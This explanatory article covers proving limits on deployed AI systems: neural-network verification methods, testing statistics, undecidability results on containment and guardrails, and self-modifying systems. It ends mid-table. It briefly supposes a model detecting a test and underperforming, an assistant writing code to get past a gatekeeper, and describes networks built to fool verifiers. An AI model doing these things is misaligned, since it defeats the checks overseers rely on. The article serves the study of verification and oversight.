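# Proving limits on what a deployed AI model can do, and what transparency adds

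## What it means to prove a limit on an AI system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. It was first developed for computer hardware and software, where failures can be expensive or deadly and engineers know, more or less, what correct behaviour would be. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind current AI systems, hoping to set firm limits on what a deployed system can do. Developers and outside evaluators now learn about a deployed model's safety mostly by testing it on many inputs, whereas a proof would also cover the inputs that nobody tried.

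### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and returns another list of numbers. Each layer computes g(Ax + b), where x is the layer's input, A is a matrix, b is a vector and g is a simple function. A common choice of g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The entries of each layer's A and b are the network's weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine the output for every possible input, including those no one will ever supply.

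*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two examples of small networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms sum to x₂, so the whole expression is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The second network, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, comes close to the maximum on some inputs but not all. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but it returns 0.07 for −100 and −100, because all three units then output zero and only a constant remains. A tester who tried only the first three pairs might well conclude that the network always approximates the maximum, even though its weights determine the error on the fourth.

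A language model is a network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exp(sᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. Software outside the network then draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network computes a fixed function, but responses to the same prompt can vary because the software draws tokens at random. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes failed when researchers repeated the same prompts under the same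 settings. About 5.5 per cent of responses failed even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software should always pick the most likely token.

An agent is a model joined to software that carries out parts of the model's output as commands, such as opening a file or sending a message, and feeds the results back as new input. The model itself only outputs probabilities, so any external effect, meaning anything the agent does outside its own computation, has to go through that software.

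A proof might bound what the model computes, how often it produces a certain output, or what effects it can have. A bound on one of these seldom yields a bound on another. If a model writes a command to wipe a disk and the surrounding software discards the command, the disk is unaffected, however probable the command was. Even perfectly secure software does not stop a person from following bad advice from the model.

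### The verification question

Nearly all the work in this field asks some version of one question. Given a function f, a set X of inputs and a property P of outputs, is it true that

∀x ∈ X: P(f(x))

or in words, does the output satisfy P for every input in X? As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, a verifier (a program that tries to prove such statements) usually works on the reverse problem and searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which P fails. If it finds one, the property is false. If it can establish that none exists, the property is proved.

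X and P together make up the specification. Bollig's second network shows why the choice of X matters. The claim "the output is within 1 of the larger input" is false for pairs of numbers in general, as −100 and −100 demonstrate, but true for pairs of numbers between 0 and 10. These pairs form a square, and the network's error is a flat, tilted surface on each of three regions of it, so the largest error must occur at a corner of some region. There are five corners, and the largest error among them is 0.853, at inputs 10 and 0. Checking these five points therefore proves the claim for every pair in the square, but working out which points to check requires the network's weights.

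P is harder to specify. Ordinary software often has a natural candidate. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), X was the set of inputs under 64 megabytes and P was that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error. No comparable formula exists for "this picture shows a dog". Bollig remarks that if we could write one down, we would probably not need the network. People instead specify properties like robustness (small changes to an image leave its label alone), fairness (a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender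 changes) or the equivalence of a large network and a smaller one meant to replace it. There is also no such formula for "gives no harmful advice", and faster verifiers do not remove this limit on proofs about language models.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. For example, Bollig's first network computes the exact maximum of its two inputs, so its output is at most 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. A crude verifier that tracks only the range of each intermediate value will find that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and so that their sum, the output, is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output is at most 1, so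 the verifier has to answer "unknown". Completeness takes a great deal of computing time, and undecidability theorems show that no verifier can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs. For a fixed ReLU network and specifications built from linear inequalities, a verifier can be both, at least in principle.

### Certificates and the trusted base

A certificate is finite evidence for a claim, in a form that a separate program can check mechanically. The simplest kind is a counterexample, which anyone with the network can check by running the network on it. Evidence that no counterexample exists is larger and may be a proof in a language such as Lean, whose core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Nobody needs to trust whatever found the proof, which matters more now that language models write so many proofs.

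A proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice but is not itself proved. Recent cases show errors in most parts of this base.

The first step is to specify what is to be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible rendering of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice that error when no proof turned up. A statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Of about 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never said that it did).

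The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a programming mistake in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A second, independently written kernel, in a version one week out of date, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated mistake. By October the Lean project was shipping a kernel with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and bugs may remain in the compiler and in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on a verified compression library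 that exposed a memory error in the runtime.

The weakest point in a proof about a neural network may be the arithmetic. Proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen hardware or software environment. These networks fooled every verifier tested, because the verifiers' proofs were true of the exact function, not the deployed one.

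### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Testing has no such gap, since it runs the deployed system itself, but passing every test only puts a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some source, the chance that n independent inputs from that source all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so 10,000 tests without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.0003 (roughly 3/n) on the failure rate. A service that answers a million requests a day could stay within this bound and still fail 300 times a day. Tests can also easily miss rarer failures. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that fails on average once in 10,000 inputs has a 36.8 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests.

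The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, using templates and paraphrases, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 tests provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.001.

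A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution of inputs tested. If failures occur on inputs that the tests almost never include but users send all the time, the system can pass every test and still have a failure rate close to one in deployment. Running more tests from the same distribution does not fix this. Extending the bound to deployment requires an argument that connects the two distributions, which is hard to make when users are actively looking for failures.

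Tests are still useful. If a system fails on one input in a hundred, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials is below 5 per cent. But the limits of testing suggest sorting guarantees by strength. The weakest cover only the particular inputs and runs that passed. Stronger ones cover a stated distribution of inputs, with a failure rate and usually a level of confidence. The strongest cover every case in X, including whichever one an attacker would pick.

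A guarantee can cover every case and still be stated as a probability. "For every prompt in X, the probability of a forbidden answer is below one in a million" is a claim of the strongest kind, even though the model's answers are random. "Averaged over typical prompts, the probability of a forbidden answer is below one in a million" is much weaker, because it could be true even if one prompt produced a forbidden answer every time.

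### What a model could do and what it does

Everything so far has concerned behaviour, which is what a system does with the inputs it gets, rather than capability, which is what it could do. Evaluators draw this distinction in slightly different ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from successfully showing it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) contrast capabilities with propensities, a model's systematic tendencies. Their example is a system that can assign staff to tasks efficiently but does it badly because it favours one gender or age group. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted a model's results better than either did alone.

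A proof about a model's behaviour fixes the model and its set-up and covers every input. A proof that a model lacks a capability must also cover every way of drawing the capability out, such as cleverer prompts, extra tools, more attempts and perhaps further training, which changes the weights and with them the function f. One reproducible success shows that the capability is there, but any number of failures may only show that the testers did not find the right approach, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

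"Provably controllable" can therefore be a claim about a system's behaviour, its capability or its effects. A claim about behaviour could mean that for every input in X the system stays within P, where P might include stopping when an operator tells it to. A claim about capability would have to mean that no elicitation method in some stated class gets the model to perform the task, for instance because the task needs a longer computation than the architecture can carry out. A claim about effects could mean that the surrounding software blocks a class of actions whatever the model outputs, which is the aim of verified agent frameworks. This last claim needs the fewest assumptions about the model, since the proof can treat the model as an unknown and even hostile source of text. It is also the only one of the three that could still hold without a new proof if the model were replaced with a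 more capable one.

### Four meanings of transparency

Calls for transparency in AI cover at least four things, which help a proof in different ways. Access to the weights provides f itself. An outsider with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. They can gather statistics or find a counterexample by chance, but they could not have known which five corners to check in Bollig's network.

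A correct explanation of how a network arrives at its outputs may shorten a proof by showing a verifier where to look. If the explanation is wrong, the only harm to a sound verifier is wasted time.

Readable reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while working towards its answer. It offers evidence about a single run. To infer a limit on the model from that evidence, one also needs the premise that the model could not have done the relevant work without writing it down.

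Public disclosure is what a developer publishes about a model and its tests. It proves nothing about f, but outsiders depend on it to judge any claim they cannot check themselves, and a small omission can make it much less useful. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which says that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not say how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore put a bound on the share of prompts that go wrong but cannot work out the share of responses that do, and responses are what users receive.

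## Why no general procedure can certify every safe program

A verifier for arbitrary programs would have to predict what any program will ever do. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can predict, for every program, even whether it will stop, a question known as the halting problem. Suppose a program D could always report correctly whether any given program halts on any given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G loops forever if D reports "halts" and stops if D reports "loops". Given its own code, G therefore halts exactly when D reports that it does not. D is wrong about G, so no such D can exist.

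If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If such a procedure existed, a person could alternate between running it and running the program, and one of the two would eventually show whether the program halts, which no procedure can determine for every program.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs compute. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. If a program that stays silent forever lacks the property, some other program q has it. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that silently runs M on w and then behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w, so a procedure that decided the property for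 every program would also solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which is easy to check.

### A puzzle followed by harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a hypothetical routine, HarmHumans, that harms people and then halts. A second program, HaltHarm, runs another program T in isolation, where T can do no damage, and then runs HarmHumans if T halts. If T searches for the solution to a puzzle and halts when it finds one, HaltHarm is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A test that could tell, for every program and input, whether harm will follow would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

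Extending this argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can simulate any program and that the world can supply it with any input such a program could take. Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every input whether even this one fixed system will do harm. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the system when it would do harm and let it act otherwise, so a strategy that sometimes stops it needlessly does not count.

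*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice, whose result concerns procedures that work for programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, but they argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be right, but the theorem does not establish this claim about what useful systems need.

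### What finite evidence can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same construction to a more practical problem. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can study the code without a time limit, and must support every verdict with a certificate. The paper considers three possible rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, or must eventually answer every request.

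If a program violates the prohibition, the number of steps it takes to perform the forbidden operation certifies the violation, and anyone can check this by running the program for that long. But not every safe program can have a certificate of compliance. Some programs run a Turing machine M on an input w and then perform the forbidden operation if M halts. Such a program is safe exactly when M never halts on w, so a gatekeeper with a certificate for every safe program of this kind could confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

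No general procedure can confirm every program that keeps a secret, or every program that leaks one. Let the secret be 0 or 1. One program runs M on w and publishes the secret if M halts, so it keeps the secret exactly when M never halts. Another program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1 it first runs M on w and publishes 0 only if M halts. Because the observer in this model sees what a program publishes but not when, the second program's outputs for the two secrets differ exactly when M never halts. Certifying all the compliant programs, or all the leaking ones, would therefore again confirm every case of non-halting. The same is true of the duty to answer. A program that runs M on w before replying leaves every request unanswered exactly when M never halts. A program that answers request number n unless M halts on w within n steps answers every request exactly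 when M never halts.

Pérez-Acle proves that, for a rule about visible behaviour, certificates can cover all the programs that meet the rule, or all those that break it, only if a finite record of what each program did is enough to show that it belongs in that group. A finite record can show that a program opened a safe, but not that it never will. People who write rules for AI agents can use this result by choosing requirements that a finite record can show a program has met, such as "publish a signed attestation before acting".

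Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it reaches an even number that is not such a sum. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested it by running it for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. The same kind of test caught a program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, at step 1,001. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify the Goldbach program, but no general method can certify every safe program of this sort.

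Every sound verifier also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the verifier's own code. This program searches for a certificate that the verifier would accept as proof that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound verifier can never accept such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program never performs the forbidden operation. Anyone who knows that the verifier is sound can therefore see that the program is safe, although the verifier cannot certify it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar construction to argue that an accurate AI system that people trust to be accurate must abstain on some questions that people can settle.

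### Time limits, partial lists and ordinary programs

Deployed systems usually limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, whether a program performs the forbidden operation becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run it for T steps and check. Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem shows that no always-correct method can be much faster on every program. For any verifier, there is a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, its verdict is wrong. An always-correct verifier must therefore run for close to T steps on this program, allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of T.

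The theorem also applies to real computers, which are finite. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it has not misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never misbehave. In principle, a verifier can therefore check any such program by running it for 2ᵐ steps. But any verifier that is always correct needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of these programs, and more memory than the programs it checks.

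The gatekeeper's position improves a great deal if it does not have to classify every program. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem concerns the set A of programs that it does admit, which must satisfy

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If it may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, A need only be a set whose members it can eventually confirm. For example, if the only programs a gatekeeper must admit are two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, it can recognise them by their form and refuse everything else. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, applies this principle at a larger scale, admitting the programs it can prove safe and rejecting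 the rest, including some that are safe.

How much this limit matters in practice depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test passed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program at every length. For confidentiality, even longer tests wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length, because these programs publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two secrets. In a separate run on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, sound methods certified 98.2 per cent for the prohibition and made no mistakes.

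So the hard cases are rare among random programs. That is reassuring if they arise by accident, but less so if an assistant writes code to get past the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle also tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them, and only the one that ran each program for the full budget got any of them right.

### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025) makes a related argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which tries to extend Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced in June 2026 that the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and that there will always be a way to prompt a system to disregard its rules.

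Vassilev assumes an ideal system with prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since a forbidden prompt has ever longer versions that are also forbidden. Vassilev then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, and then output x. Its length in bits would be about log₂ n plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, contradicting the statement it had proved. Hence, for large n, no valid proof of the statement exists for any forbidden prompt, although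 the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

This is a known form of Gödel's theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin, and it does not support NIST's summary. The unprovable truths are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, whereas a guardrail only has to work out whether the policy forbids the prompt. The imagined program also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires a procedure for telling which prompts are forbidden. A defender could use that procedure as the filter. The simplest counterexample is a filter that blocks every prompt, since it is finite, satisfies all of Vassilev's assumptions and lets no forbidden prompt through.

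A second theorem covers real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text. Its proof allows for the possibility that the statement is false of every forbidden prompt. In that case the theorem counts as satisfied because no proof of the statement would pass the check, but being unable to prove a false statement is not a limitation.

Rice's theorem does support a weaker claim. If prompts may contain arbitrary programs, and the policy forbids those that would do harm when run, then no filter can classify every prompt correctly. It will block some harmless prompts or admit some harmful ones, and its designers can choose to err towards blocking. NIST's practical advice is to keep searching for new failures, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when they fail. This is sensible, but empirical evidence supports it better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public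 competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate.

### Systems that change themselves

A proof about an AI system may not hold after the system rewrites itself, because the result is a different program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. Its main result is that no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether a safety property will survive the next application of Φ. The proof uses Rice's theorem. Whether Φ preserves a program's safety status is itself a property of the program's behaviour, and the theorem applies if some programs have that property and others lack it.

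The theorem assumes that what the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how the current version's code is written. This is an odd fit for a system that edits its own code. As stated, the theorem also counts a program that never outputs anything as unsafe. That makes more sense for a rule requiring an answer than for a rule prohibiting something, though the same argument works if such a program counts as safe instead.

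Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This does not follow. A system could keep revising how it composes replies but send every reply through a filter it cannot alter. Its behaviour might never stop changing, yet a single proof about the filter would cover every version. Gumbau Mezquita would count the fixed filter as a loss of generality, and perhaps it is, but a much smaller one than ceasing to change.

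*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from similar theorems. Its impossibility results require unbounded runs and proposed changes that can refer to the procedure evaluating them, and they do not hold when evaluation has a time limit. The paper recommends restricted kinds of update, staged deployment and one-sided checks that give up completeness for safety. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two statistical conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects changes. If δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts a dangerous change at step n, the sum of all the δₙ must be finite. The corresponding sum for beneficial changes must be infinite so that the system can keep improving. Any constant error rate above zero violates the first condition, because the sum then grows without limit. The paper proves that both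 conditions can hold together in some circumstances but not in others.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the broadest claim, that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. The paper takes recursively self-improving superintelligence as its worst case and distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it decides what would be good for the passenger and may drive to the gym. Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. He objects to delegated control because it leaves the AI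 in charge, and he argues that the two intermediate kinds trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

The paradox shows that no agent can carry out every order a person could state. It does not rule out a car that reliably stops when told to, and a specification can include that order and leave out the contradictory ones. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify and fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, so the disagreement is about how far such methods extend. Most of the remaining case is expert opinion and impossibility results from other fields, which may justify pessimism but are not a proof.

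*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a later version of the argument from a podcast interview, in which permanent AI safety is compared to a perpetual motion machine. On this argument, guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, and formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it. The recent errors in Lean's kernel lend this some support. They are a reason to doubt the trusted base of any particular proof, but they give no reason to think that no proof can exist.

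### Systems designed to be provable

Together, the theorems show that no automatic procedure can sort every program correctly, and that no check made before running a program can always be right and always be much faster than running it. But these results are about all the programs in some broad class, so a proof about one particular system can still be possible, especially if its designers built it with the proof in mind.

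In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but their main point is that this limit need not apply to AIs that always halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle examine the output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs. A language model has far too many inputs for this to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,000,000 different texts a million tokens long. The obstacle is then the amount of computation rather than undecidability, and verifiers can reduce that amount by exploiting a network's structure.

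Their other proposal avoids the search. The system runs a checker on each output and, if the checker rejects it, returns a fixed reply that the checker approves. This guarantees that every output meets the specification, for every prompt and any model that always halts, without any analysis of the model. But no one knows how to write a checker that recognises every harmful answer, so an output that passes can still be harmful.

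The halting problem reappears with agents because, although each call to the model halts, the software around it may keep calling the model indefinitely. A checker that waits for a final result may never receive one. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces the whole system to stop, and they want the limit to be small enough to make analysis practical. They note that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one fixed finite system may still be intractable, and that no algorithm can verify safety across all possible finite configurations. Both objections are correct, but only the first is a problem for a developer who needs a proof about the system it is about to deploy.

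Proof-carrying code requires whoever supplies a program to include a proof that it obeys the rules, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. The gatekeeper rejects safe programs that lack proofs, so the scheme is sound but incomplete. Writing the proofs has always been the hard part. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) notes that, because of Rice's theorem, no prover can be fully automatic for all programs. Users have to supply invariants, statements that stay true each time a program goes round a loop, and non-experts find these hard to write. Language models can now do much of this work, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show. A gatekeeper could therefore refuse to run any program an AI assistant writes unless it comes with a proof.

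## Proving properties of a neural network from its weights

A network usually has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a verifier works with whole sets of them. It takes a set X, such as every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph, and uses the weights to calculate limits on what the network can output for inputs in X. If P allows every output within those limits, the property holds for every input in X.

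### Bounds, lines and cases

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is small enough to work through by hand. It returns x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so for x between −1 and 1 the output is at most 1. A program would need a way to prove this without trying every x.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each number in the network's computation with a range. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. In a larger network, the method computes the upper limit of each weighted sum from the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights, and does the reverse for the lower limit. This takes little more computation than running the network. But the bound of 2 is twice the true maximum, because the method treats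 the two units as independent when they share an input and cannot both be at 1. Such errors compound with depth. In tests on digit classifiers with layers of 256 units, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds at some of the inner layers. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers and by up to 792 in networks with six.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of numbers. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

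λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The lower lines add up to λ₁x − λ₂x. This is always 0 if the slopes are equal, but it can fall to −1 if λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0. Any slopes in the permitted range give a correct bound, so a program can hunt for the tightest one without risking a false proof. CROWN, a widely used method, carries lines like these back from the output to the input through every layer, and its successor α-CROWN also searches for the best slopes.

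The other remedy is to split the region into cases, here at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again between 0 and 1. With this split, even plain intervals give the exact range of y.

Linear relaxation is exact for this network without any splitting, but it often isn't. Take ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1. The output is 0 for negative x, then rises to 0.5 and stays there. To bound it from above, we need an upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second, which gives (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5), where λ is the slope of the lower line. The best slope is 1/2, which gives a bound of 0.75. If we split the range at x = 0, both units are 0 on the negative side. On the positive side, the first unit is exactly x, and a slope of 1 for the second gives x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, the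 true maximum.

In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, discards the cases they settle, splits the remaining ones and repeats. It usually splits on whether the input to some ReLU is positive or negative. For a ReLU network the process must end, because once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers run with a time limit and return "unknown" if they reach it.

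### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 or 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was inconveniently large for certified aircraft hardware, with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which do not show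 how the system behaves in the situations between them.

Splitting 300 ReLU units into their two cases could produce about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU two variables, for the values before and after the function, and lets them be inconsistent while it searches for a solution. It repairs inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that once they had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the rest.

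One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right". Katz and colleagues proved it for one network in about five hours and 20 minutes, after 58,914 splits. A second property set an upper limit on the clear-of-conflict score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this for 41 of the 45 networks took four and a half days in total, and the program timed out on the other four. A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option under similar conditions, was false for 35 networks. This was because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

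The same paper proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But a method that could always decide quickly whether a counterexample exists would also solve many other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows of such a method. The problem is this hard because a network can encode the puzzle of choosing which statements are true so that a logical formula holds. Each input stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One half of the network computes whether the formula holds, and the other half outputs a positive number unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first half output 1 and the second half output 0 solves the puzzle, so finding one is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

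This describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built this way, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers settled all of them in 2026.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

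The competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, won in 2026. It includes each assumption about a unit's sign in the calculation of the bounds, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of cases at once. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The figures below, from Ladner and colleagues, are its results on six benchmarks.

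| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
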